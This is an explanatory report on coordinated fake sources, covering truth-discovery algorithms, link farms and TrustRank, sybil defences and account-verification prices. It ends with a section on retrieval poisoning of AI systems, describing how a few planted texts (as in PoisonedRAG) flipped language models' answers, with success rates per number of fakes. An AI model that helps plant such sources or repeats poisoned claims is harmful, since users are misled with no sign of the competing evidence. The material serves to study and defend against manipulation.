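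Dong and colleagues also tested the full method against deliberate falsifiers in a simulation with 25 other sources. Even 1,000 fakes could not change a single fact when they copied all their answers from one leader. Six were enough when they copied only half of their answers on facts other than the target. Four were enough when the leader was right about everything except the target and the others copied 80% of its answers, though changing five facts at once took more than 700 of these fakes. The honest sources were the same throughout, so the number needed to change one fact depended only on how the fakes answered other questions.

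Copy detection is circular, because the algorithm has to identify which answers are false before it can detect shared mistakes. Blogs A and B share only one claim. The probability of copying is 99% if the algorithm classifies 1913 as wrong, but 23% if it classifies 1913 as right, in which case the blogs keep most of their votes. Copy detection therefore does little against fakes that have published nothing else, unless other evidence establishes the date first.

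A shared mistake is also weaker evidence of copying when there are few possible wrong answers. With two possible wrong answers instead of 100, it multiplies the odds of copying by only 8. Honest sources can also make the same mistake without copying, such as swapping two digits. Dong and colleagues partly correct for this in an extension that treats a common wrong answer as weaker evidence.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

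Google researchers applied the same kind of loop to a large part of the web. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) scored pages by how many of their factual claims were probably correct. Sixteen extraction programs had collected 2.8 billion statements about facts such as Barack Obama's nationality from more than two billion pages. These programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the method estimates separately whether a page really makes a claim and whether the claim is true. It scored 119 million pages with at least five usable statements.

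The trust scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

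The loop ranked true claims above false ones more reliably when its initial scores came from outside the web pages. The researchers set those scores by comparing extracted claims with Freebase, a public database of facts, and a standard measure of ranking quality rose from 0.44 to 0.69. This could also make an attack harder, because outnumbering the honest pages on one question doesn't change the initial scores. The evaluation didn't test that, since it covered only ordinary errors and no planted ones.

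The method also lacked copy detection, so a site that had copied correct facts from elsewhere could earn as much trust as one that had researched them. Comparing every pair of sources is feasible for 877 bookstores (about 385,000 pairs) but much harder for a million websites (500 billion pairs). Dong and colleagues' 2015 paper describes copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem.

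### Attackers who adapt

In Maguluri and colleagues' experiments, the fake sources told the same lie regardless of how it affected their trust scores. Researchers have also designed attacks that take trust scores into account. These attacks target crowdsourcing, where people submit answers or measurements and an algorithm combines them.

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) covers questions with numerical answers. The attacker adds malicious workers and uses optimization to choose answers that push the final estimates for the targeted items as far from the truth as possible. No single number of malicious workers marks the point where the attack succeeds, since an estimate can be slightly wrong or very wrong. An extreme answer has a stronger pull on the estimate but may also reduce the weight the algorithm gives that worker.

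That attacker needs a good idea of what everyone else has submitted. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes DeepPois, an attack on TruthFinder in which the attacker sees only the readings of its own devices and the results that the system announces. DeepPois uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to improve from one attempt to the next while staying hidden. In experiments, it earned more reward than two simpler attacks. Reward can't be converted into a number of fakes, but the result suggests that ACCU's perfect score against five predictable liars is a best case. An attacker targeting an AI search tool would get similar feedback, because the public can see the tool's answers too.

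### From database tables to language models

A truth-discovery algorithm has a table of many sources and many questions, while a language model answering a question about the footbridge has only that question and perhaps ten pages. It may recognise some of the publishers from its training, but ten pages on one subject don't show how often each source is right about other things. Without those records, the model can't discount fakes as ACCU did when there were five, and its source weights can't invert as ACCU's did when there were ten.

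The simpler result, that coordinated fakes win when they roughly match the number of honest sources the system counts, could carry over to a model that reads web pages. If it did, about five fakes among the ten pages a model reads would be enough on any topic, however many honest pages existed elsewhere. This is a guess from two datasets with median support of 4 and 14, both far below the support for a famous fact.

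The real number could be higher because a language model has already learned many facts in pretraining, which h does not include. It can also match "O'Leary, Timothy J." and "Timothy J O'Leary" as the same person, so support from honest sources is less likely to be split between the two forms. On the other hand, a model's answer may depend on how confidently a page is written as well as on how many pages agree.

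In a small test by Maguluri and colleagues, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly between conflicting database entries in 185 of 200 cases. In a separate test, it saw 50 conflicts ten times each and never changed its answer, even on the two it got wrong. In both of those, it chose the entry with the higher stated confidence, although the study's rules ranked the more specific entry higher. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking a vote would not have corrected either mistake. Neither test used coordinated fakes, so the results don't show how many it would take to flip a language model's answer.

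## What did link farms show about buying apparent support?

Search engines were among the first large systems to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and people have been selling website owners fake agreement, in the form of links, since the late 1990s. PageRank, the ranking algorithm Google was built on, counts a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and gives the vote more weight if many pages link to the page it comes from. This resembles the loop in a truth-discovery algorithm, except that the votes support a whole page rather than a particular claim on it.

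PageRank can be pictured as a person clicking through the web forever. With probability c, usually 0.85, the person follows a random link on the current page. Otherwise the person jumps to a random page among all N pages on the web. A page's rank is the share of time the person spends there:

rank of a page = c × (rank received through links) + (1 − c)/N.

In PageRank, each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. The weak point is that every page also gets a little rank just for existing, so anyone who can create pages can create rank.

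### How many pages it takes to match a rival

A link farm is a set of web pages that someone builds to link to a target page and raise its search rank. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved which layout gives the target the most rank. All k farm pages link only to the target, and the target links back to them. Let t be the target's rank and f the rank of each farm page. If no outside page links to the farm, then

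t = ckf + (1 − c)/N

f = ct/k + (1 − c)/N.

Substituting for f gives t(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore

t = (ck + 1) ÷ ((1 + c)N).

The average page has a rank of 1/N if every page on the web has at least one outgoing link. With c = 0.85 and k farm pages, the target's rank is (0.46k + 0.54) times the average, so each added farm page adds 0.46 times the average rank.

| Rival's rank, as a multiple of the average | Farm pages needed to match it |
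|---|---|
| 10 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2,176 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2.2 million |

The links back to the farm account for much of the boost in rank. Without them, each farm page would add only 0.13 of an average page's rank, and matching the rival's rank of 1,000 would take about 7,800 pages.

Spammers can also raise their rank by cooperating. Two spammers with 1,000 farm pages each can get their targets to 460 times the average rank by working alone. If the two targets link to each other instead of back to their farms, both reach 851 times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the results for four farms of 100 pages each, across all 1,606 of the best ways to connect their targets. A target's rank ranged from 32 to 165 times the average, compared with 46 for a farm on its own. Some ways of connecting them therefore leave a partner worse off than it would be alone, and the paper suggests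 that such a partner might leave or charge the others in return for staying.

Cooperation reduces the number of pages needed to reach a given rank, but that number still grows in proportion to the rival's rank. A group of pages with no links from outside can't hold more total rank than the same number of average pages, so matching a page with a million times the average rank takes close to a million pages even with a perfect layout. The number of fakes needed to win a plain majority vote grows with honest support in the same way.

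Search engines combine PageRank with other signals, such as how well a page's text matches the query, so a spammer competes only with pages on the same subject. The footbridge might have only three such pages, each with few links, and a farm of a few dozen pages could be enough to outrank them.

### Why spammers stopped building pages and borrowed reputations

A link from an established page is worth far more than one from a farm page. Suppose outside links bring the target an amount of rank λ. The full formula is then

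t = (cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N) ÷ (1 − c²).

If λ equals the rank of one average page, it raises the target's rank as much as 1/(1 − c), or 6.7, farm pages would. For example, a page with 1,000 times the average rank and 50 outgoing links passes 20 average pages' worth of rank through each link. One such link is worth 133 farm pages, so 17 of them can replace the whole farm of 2,176. If a farm page costs $1, a spammer should be willing to pay up to $133 for one of these links.

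The required λ still grows with the rival's rank, but the spammer no longer has to build that rank one page at a time. The spammer can instead get links from sites that already have rank, and how hard this is depends on what the owners charge or how well they guard their sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards as places where spammers got links without paying.

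Google's current spam policy lists several of these shortcuts. It prohibits buying links with money, goods or services to raise a page's rank, and placing content on hacked sites. It also prohibits buying expired domains, which are web addresses their owners have given up, to exploit their old reputation. One of its examples is casino content on a former elementary school's site. A site with a good reputation also may not host outside material that is there mainly to benefit from that reputation, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site.

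According to the same policy, Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. This makes an established site valuable to a spammer even if nobody links to the new page. It might also explain why AI systems picked up Thomas Germain's website but not Liu and colleagues' self-hosted one.

### TrustRank: giving rank only to sites that a person has checked

If the free rank in PageRank is what makes farms work, one solution is to stop giving it to everyone. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a way to do that. Their experiment treated whole websites as the unit and had four steps:

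1. Order all sites by how much of the web a reader can reach from them by following links. This is PageRank with every link reversed.
2. Have a person examine the sites at the top of the list and approve the reputable ones.
3. Divide all the free rank among the approved sites and give none to any other site.
4. Run the PageRank calculation with these starting values. Trust flows out from the approved sites along their links, and it weakens with each step and with each additional link that a site has.

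The method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. A farm with no links from the trusted part of the web gets no trust, regardless of its size. In the farm formula, the term with k disappears and leaves

t = cλ ÷ (1 − c²),

where λ is now the trust that comes in through outside links. Once the target has a single farm page to exchange links with, a million more add nothing.

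The experiment used the 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. The top 25,000 candidates included a lot of spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory, which made their sites look like excellent starting points. The researchers removed candidates that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 by hand and approved 178, all controlled by identifiable organisations such as universities, government bodies or companies.

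To test the method, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total rank, and drew 50 sites from each group. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the sample from the second-highest PageRank group and peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

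TrustRank helped much less further down the ranking. Its top ten groups contained only 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sampled sites in those groups were still spam, compared with 18% in the whole sample. The results also depend on the judgement of one person, Gyöngyi, who classified the test sites after learning from search-engine staff how they identify spam.

TrustRank also does little to protect obscure topics. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so the method gave them no trust whether they were honest or fake. An amateur historian's site about the footbridge could easily be one of them. Vetting a few sites mainly protects the well-connected part of the web, where prominent topics are.

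TrustRank makes links from a farm's own pages worthless, but a spammer can still buy or steal links from trusted pages, and these pass on trust as well as honest links do. The TrustRank paper illustrates this with a web of seven pages, in which a bad page with a link from a good page gets a trust score of 0.13, slightly above the 0.12 of one of the good pages.

### Spam mass: measuring how much support comes from nowhere

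Trust scores can also expose a farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a measure called relative spam mass, on which they and two colleagues published a full paper in 2006. It takes three steps:

1. Calculate each site's ordinary PageRank, p.
2. Calculate it again with free rank only for sites known to be good. Call the result q.
3. Divide the difference by the ordinary rank: (p − q)/p.

A result near 1 means almost all of the site's rank comes from pages outside the known good group, while a result near 0 means the rank can be traced back to that group.

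If the target of a 1,000-page farm also has the outside link from the earlier example, worth 20 average pages, its ordinary rank is 521 times the average. When the outside link's rank comes entirely from known good sites, the target's rank in the second calculation is 61 times the average, so its spam mass is 0.88. Doubling the farm raises the ordinary rank to 981 times the average and the spam mass to 0.94. A bigger farm therefore raises the target's rank but also makes the spam easier to detect, just as a large group of agreeing reports makes a Bayesian reader suspect a bloc.

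On the AltaVista data, the method flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and about 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large link farms. That percentage measures false alarms but doesn't show how many farms the method missed. A small farm with a few good outside links would be much harder to detect.

Other methods detect farms by their link patterns. Software tends to build farms in regular patterns, so an unusual number of pages with exactly the same number of links suggests spam. Spammers can make the pattern irregular and lose only some of the rank. Another method looks for groups of pages that pass rank around among themselves, but bloggers who often cite each other can produce the same pattern, so link analysis can't determine whether pages support each other honestly.

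### How Google responded, from Google bombs to Penguin

Search engines also use the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it leads to. In 2003 bloggers exploited this by linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which became Google's top result for the phrase. Such pranks became known as Google bombs, and they were fairly easy because hardly any pages competed for such phrases. In January 2007 Google announced an algorithm that reduced the effect of many Google bombs, and searches for the phrases then mostly returned articles about the pranks.

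Bought links worked on commercially valuable searches too. In February 2011, David Segal of The New York Times reported that the American retailer J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It ranked above Samsonite's own website for "Samsonite carry on luggage". A search consultant working for the newspaper found 2,015 pages, many on unrelated sites, that linked phrases such as "evening dresses" to J.C. Penney's dresses page. The retailer denied having approved the links and fired its search consultants. After the newspaper showed Google its evidence, J.C. Penney fell from first to 71st place for the Samsonite search within about two hours.

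The number of linking pages is close to the 2,176 in the farm calculation only by coincidence, since the links differed in value and Google used many signals besides PageRank. The case does show that a couple of thousand links could help a retailer outrank a manufacturer in a search for the manufacturer's own brand. It also shows that Google could undo the effect very quickly once someone had pointed it out, although its automatic systems had failed to do so over the holiday season.

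On 24 April 2012 Google launched Penguin, an update that automatically demoted sites for tactics such as link schemes. Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of searches in English. In September 2016 Google began running Penguin continuously and changed it to discount spam links instead of demoting whole sites. In the earlier cost formula, discounting links lowers s, the share of purchased support that gets through. Nobody outside Google knows how low s is, so the formula can't give a current price for a search ranking.

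Attention then shifted from links to the pages themselves. In March 2024, Google prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers (Google, 2024). The rule applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so Google doesn't have to prove that a text is machine-written. One example in the current policy is creating multiple sites to hide that the content is mass-produced, which is close to faking a consensus.

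### What the rules say about AI answers

In March 2025, Google changed its general definition of spam from deceptive web content to deceptive techniques, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025). Both versions were about getting content to rank highly, and neither mentioned AI answers. Since May 2026 the definition has also included "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

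Google published a guide to AI search optimization on the same day as that change. According to Previsible's *Google Just Published Its First Official Guide to AI Search Optimization*, Google acknowledges in the guide that AI features draw on mentions of a brand in blogs, videos and forums, but warns that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because ranking systems look for quality and other systems block spam. This is Google's own assessment, and the company has an obvious reason to discourage the practice.

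Some evidence supports it. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test of 100 searches for business software by Lily Ray, a search consultant. Of the Google AI answers that cited a "best of" list in which the publisher ranked itself first, 83% did not recommend that publisher. The same trick worked for Germain, but business software has plenty of rival pages. The test doesn't show how often the answers would have recommended these companies without the lists, and Ray sells advice to companies that Google has penalised.

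Google's enforcement has become more frequent but less uniform. Rijo counts four Google spam updates in 2026 by early October. Later that month, Montti (2026) reported in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* that Google had extended its guidelines to another category of spam in user-generated content, the material people post on other people's sites. But according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, on 28 August 2026 the company stopped imposing manual penalties in the European Economic Area on pages that exploit a host site's reputation, though it may rank them separately from the host.

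When asked about lists written to influence AI search, Google's John Mueller said that Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). The history of links makes that plausible, but the J.C. Penney links worked for months before Google acted on them.

### Why an AI answer is a different target from a ranked list

Much of this history applies to AI search because a page usually has to rank well before a model can read it. Farms, bought links and expired domains can all help a fake source reach the top-k, and any defence that lowers its rank also helps keep it out of the answer. A given rank should therefore cost about the same in ordinary search and AI search, but the rank an attacker needs is different.

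A spammer who wants the top position has to outrank the best page on the subject, but an attacker who wants five of the ten pages that a model reads only has to get five fakes above the sixth-best page. Suppose that PageRank alone sets the order, and that the best page has a million times the average rank and the sixth has 1,000 times. A spammer would then need a farm of about 2.2 million pages to take first place. The attacker would need five farms of about 2,176 pages each, or roughly 10,900 pages in total, which is 200 times fewer. If five fakes out of ten are enough to change the answer, the number of pages an attacker needs depends more on the rank of the sixth-best page than on that of the best.

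A link farm page only has to contain a link, and no one needs to read it, whereas a fake source for an AI answer has to state the false claim in text that the model will accept and appear independent of the other sources. Language models have made these fake sources much cheaper to produce.

The main difference for the user is that a successful attack on an AI system can hide the competing sources. When J.C. Penney ranked first in searches for Samsonite luggage, Samsonite's own site was still listed below it, so a shopper could compare the two. An AI answer often gives a single conclusion, so someone who asks when the footbridge opened may see only 1913, even if the model also read the council's page, which gives 1931. An answer that reports the disagreement and links to both pages would keep some of the protection of a list, but the reader depends on the model to mention it.

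After Google's 2007 fix, anyone who searched for "miserable failure" and opened one of the top articles could learn about the prank. But Germain's BBC article about the hot-dog hoax may have had the opposite effect on AI systems.

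## Can fake identities be made expensive?

Link farms and networks of fake blogs work because one person can appear to be many. Computer scientists call each false identity a sybil, a term from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper studies peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers store files for each other without a central server. Such a network protects a file by keeping copies on several machines, but the copies give no protection if one attacker runs all the machines under different names. Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, an attacker can always do this, except under conditions that large networks are unlikely to meet.

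### Why an attacker can pass as a crowd

To check whether two identities belong to different people, a computer can ask an authority, test the identities itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur examines the case where there is no authority.

A direct test must require a task that one participant could not do alone. The task might be a puzzle that takes a computer many guesses to solve but only one step to check. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve, so an attacker with 500 times that computer's power can pass as 500 users.

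Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzle under one name and reuse the same computer for the next. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, one ordinary computer can register 8,640 identities a day. Storage is a partial exception, because the network can keep checking that each identity still holds a large file of its own. But then the test uses most of the network's storage.

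Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers makes fake identities easier to create. Suppose the network admits any newcomer for whom three members vouch. An attacker with three accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain 333 identities in a network with 999 honest members by approaching separate groups of three under a new name each time.

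To keep fake identities out, all participants need nearly equal resources, everyone has to test all identities at once, and each new identity needs more participants vouching for it than there are attackers. Websites are far from meeting these conditions, because they appear one at a time and their owners range from hobbyists to governments.

### Certification

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate sybils completely, but Douceur offers no way for the certifying authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. Governments come closest to ensuring this. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) acknowledge that asking for a driver's licence number would make an attack much harder, but they point out that users around the world may not agree on one body to trust, that attackers would have a single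 target, and that demanding sensitive information scares people away.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) mentions the "pseudonym party", where people prove in person that they exist. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can collect two credentials, which meets Douceur's requirement that identities be tested simultaneously.

Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that derives identities from internet addresses and so depends on ICANN, which oversees their allocation. Website domain names also come from a central system, but one person can buy a thousand of them. Certificates linking each site to its owner would let a search engine count each owner only once, though an attacker could still pay other people to be listed as owners.

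### Puzzles, fees and phone numbers

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) describes resource tests as a way to make attacks harder but not to end them. Attackers have found ways around most of these tests. They can copy CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to be easy only for people, onto their own websites for visitors to solve. They can get around a limit on accounts per internet address by using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that each have their own address.

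A fee has an advantage over a puzzle because the attacker can't spend the same money twice. If each identity costs $2, a budget of $1,000 buys 500 of them, whether the system tests them all at once or at different times. Richer attackers can still buy more identities, and the fee can't be higher than honest users will pay.

Most large platforms charge something like a fee without collecting it. They send a code by text message to anyone who opens an account, so every account needs access to a phone number. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these verifications, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their daily prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the article in *Science* that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these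 averages, from data collected between July 2024 and July 2025:

| Verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
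| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. But those prices protect Japanese and Australian users only where a foreign account would stand out. WhatsApp and Telegram show phone numbers, so a campaign needs local ones. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where a campaign can use accounts from the cheapest country.

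The listed price can also understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but which many platforms now block. At 26 cents an attempt, with no refund for failures, a working account would cost $1.24 at the lower success rate and 29 cents at the higher one.

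Either way, verification is a small part of a campaign's total cost. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired charged about $1.08 per post, roughly ten times the price of a verification for X. Regulation might raise the price of an account. The UK banned SIM farms in April 2025, but the index data above end three months later, too soon to show much effect.

### Counting relationships instead of identities

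SybilGuard uses friendships to limit fake identities. Each identity is a point in a network, and a link joins two people who know each other and trust each other not to cheat. An attacker can create any number of fakes and link them together, but linking a fake to an honest user requires fooling a real person. These links are called attack edges, and creating more fakes doesn't by itself add any, so an attacker with a million fakes may have only ten.

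The method has three steps:

1. Each user randomly pairs up incoming and outgoing links and keeps the pairing fixed, so that a message arriving by a given link always leaves by the same one.
2. Each user sends out a route of fixed length that follows these pairings. In a network of a million users, the length is about 2,000 steps.
3. A user who wants to check a stranger accepts the stranger only if their two routes cross.

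Two honest users' routes are very likely to cross. A fake's route can reach an honest user's route only through an attack edge. Because the pairings are fixed, all routes that enter through the same attack edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. With 2,000 steps, there are at most about 2,000 different routes through each attack edge, and the checking user accepts one identity for each route. This limits the number of fakes accepted per attack edge, however many the attacker creates. The limit grows roughly as √n × log n, where n is the number of honest users.

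Two thousand fakes per fooled person is still a lot, and with more than about 15,000 attack edges there is no ceiling, because honest users' routes pass through fake accounts too often. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long route with many short ones. This lowered the ceiling to about ten fakes per attack edge in a million-user network, with up to about 100,000 attack edges. The new ceiling grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. They also proved that no method based on the same property of social networks can lower it below a constant number of fakes per attack edge.

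SumUp, a system from 2009, limits votes instead of identities. Whoever collects the votes on an item gives each link in the network a capacity, which is the number of votes it can carry. Links near the collector can carry many votes, while most distant links can carry one. SumUp then finds the largest set of votes that can reach the collector without exceeding any link's capacity. A thousand fakes behind one distant attack edge get one vote between them. The limits rarely block honest votes, because only a small share of users vote on any item and their votes seldom need the same links.

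Mohaisen and Kim note that even very popular items get votes from only about 1% of users. In a network of a million honest users, that means 10,000 votes. An attacker whose fakes all vote would need these numbers of attack edges:

| System | Fakes counted per attack edge | To outvote 10,000 honest users | To outvote 3 honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | about 2,000 | about 5 | 1 |
| SybilLimit | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1 |
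| SumUp | about 1 | about 10,000 | 4 |

With SumUp, as with a majority vote, the flip number rises with the number of honest votes, but the attacker needs a new relationship for each additional vote instead of a new account. None of the three systems offers much protection for an obscure item with three honest votes.

### Where real social networks differ

These limits depend on honest users being well connected to each other. The network has to be *fast mixing*, meaning that someone who follows random links soon ends up at a random place, wherever they started. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough despite the tight communities in those networks.

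Later findings were less encouraging. A comparison of several defences showed that they all work by finding the cluster of closely connected users around a trusted user. In a network with strong communities, they can mistake honest users in a distant cluster for fakes, and an attacker does best by linking to users in the trusted user's cluster. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* reports that Schoenebeck and colleagues defeated defences of this type by attacking the edge of the network, where honest users have few links.

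Attack edges may also be easier to get than the theory assumes. Yu and colleagues had in mind relationships like those between coworkers or relatives. On social networking sites, many users accept friend requests from strangers out of curiosity, so a friend list there is a poor record of whom someone trusts.

### Why a formula that treats all websites alike can't resist fakes

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved a more general result about formulas that calculate scores from a network of links or ratings. Traupman explains that such a formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping the names of the sites would swap their scores. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric formula can resist sybils, apart from useless ones that give every site the same score.

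Suppose a newspaper and the attacker's blog both link to the town council's site, and a site's score is the number of links it receives. The council scores two and the others score zero. The attacker then builds a copy of all three sites, with the same links between them, and the fake council also scores two. Any other symmetric formula, meaning one that uses only the pattern of links, would also give each copy the same score as its original, because both have the same position in the pattern. The attacker started with a site that ranked below the council and now has one that ties with it. The spammers who copied a whole web directory before the TrustRank experiment did something very similar.

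An asymmetric formula can break the tie by measuring trust from a chosen starting site. Suppose a reader already trusts the register of historic bridges, which links to the real council. A *max-flow* score measures how much trust can flow from the register to each site when every link has a limited capacity. The real council gets one unit and the fake council gets none, because no path of links leads from the register to the fake. Adding a million fake sites would not create such a path. Cheng and Friedman proved that asymmetric scores of this kind resist sybils. TrustRank applies the same idea to web pages by starting from sites that a person has approved.

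The proof does not cover the combined score of many fakes, which can grow without limit under max-flow even though no fake can score higher than its maker (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, 2021). If the register also links to the attacker's blog, and the blog links to ten fake sites, each of the ten gets one unit when the reader scores it separately. A system that checks corroboration by counting the trusted sites that give 1913 will then count ten. SumUp avoids this by calculating the flow for all voters together, so the ten have to share the single unit that reaches the blog.

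An AI system that gives every retrieved page one vote is completely symmetric, and no better way of counting the votes will fix that. It needs outside information about which sites to trust or who owns them. Search engines use such information but keep much of it secret. Christiano (2016) observed in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are protected only by secrecy, low stakes or side information about malicious users.

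*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in a marketplace where AI agents buy online services. If the marketplace ranks sellers by their number of customers, a seller can invent customers and pay itself, losing only the transaction fees. The paper's alternative starts from the sellers a buyer already uses and passes trust through their other customers to the new sellers those customers pay. To get any of this trust, an attacker has to spend real money with a seller the buyer already uses.

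In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation under this method cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a rule that counted shared customers. The added security didn't reduce accuracy, since the method ranked the buyer's actual next seller first 23.6% of the time, against 3.7% for ranking by number of customers. But the cost in dollars would still be small, because buyers in the full dataset spent about $37 on average, and 20% of that is about $7.50.

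### Which parts of a fake source AI has made cheaper

Generative AI has made the written parts of a fake source cheaper to produce. An attacker who once had to write twenty local-history blogs in twenty voices can now have a model write them. The reporter Justin Elliott's near miss with a fictional company website is an example of faked text. AI can also fake style and personas. University of Cambridge researchers say that bots can now adapt their messages to seem more human and to relate to other accounts, and they cite a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

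A verified account still requires a phone number and SIM hardware, which a language model can't produce. But a verification costs less than a dollar in most countries, so this has never been much of an obstacle there. AI makes such an account more useful to an attacker but doesn't make it cheaper.

Age is harder to fake, because nobody can register a domain in the past. Friedman and Resnick, as summarised in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, showed that when new names are easy to create, people have to distrust newcomers. This makes old names valuable but disadvantages honest newcomers. Attackers can also buy old identities instead of waiting for new ones to age. Some of the vendors in the Cambridge research resell existing accounts, and Google's rule against exploiting expired domains suggests that spammers buy old websites too.

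A good history takes work as well as time. Yu and colleagues warned that sybils can behave well at first and attack later. Keeping hundreds of accounts active and plausible for a year used to require many people, but the automated conversations on X suggest that software can now do much of that work. The accounts still need the year, so this method won't work for an attacker who wants to respond to today's news.

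To get a link from a trusted site, an attacker has to persuade or pay the people who run it, or hack the site. AI helps with persuasion at most. In the link-farm calculation, one link from a well-connected page was worth 133 farm pages, and making text easier to produce doesn't change that ratio.

A ranking program can check a site's age and links before passing its pages to a language model. If the model then receives only the text of ten pages, it has to judge them by that text alone, which AI can write.

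## How many planted pages change an AI system's answer?

Once the ranking program selects a fake page, that page competes only with the few other texts that the model reads. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) published an early count of how many fake texts an attacker needs. They took 100 factual questions, such as when the iPhone SE came out, and chose a false answer to each. For each question, they added five fake texts to a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The system read five texts before answering, and it gave the attacker's answer to 97 of the 100 questions with both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, which were leading models at the time.

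### Why the size of the database hardly matters

The program that searches the database passes on only the five texts most similar to the question, so a planted text about the iPhone SE only has to match the question more closely than the genuine texts about the iPhone SE do. Planted texts made up 96% of those that reached the model. When Zou and colleagues tried the same questions on a database of 21 million passages, eight times as large, the success rate was 95%.

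The number of texts the model read mattered much more. When it read more than five, genuine texts filled the extra places and the attack worked less often. Planting more than five texts helped little when the model read only five, because it didn't read the extra ones.

This program ranked texts by similarity alone, so a place near the top cost less than it would in web search.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts were planted. The system gave the attacker's answer to 48% of the questions with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. A model that took a majority vote would have given the attacker's answer only when at least three texts were planted. Part of this difference arises because the system had answered only 70 of the 100 questions correctly before the attack. But even if one planted text was enough to produce the attacker's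 answer on all 30 of the others, it also did so on at least 18 of the 70, and two planted texts did so on at least 46.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber those that contain the correct answer. These figures conflict with that claim less than they appear to, because a text can be on the right subject without containing the answer, so there may be no correct texts for a single planted one to outnumber. But if the system had answered a question correctly before the attack, at least one of the texts probably contained the answer. A single planted text therefore seems to change some answers without being in the majority.

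### From one page to ten

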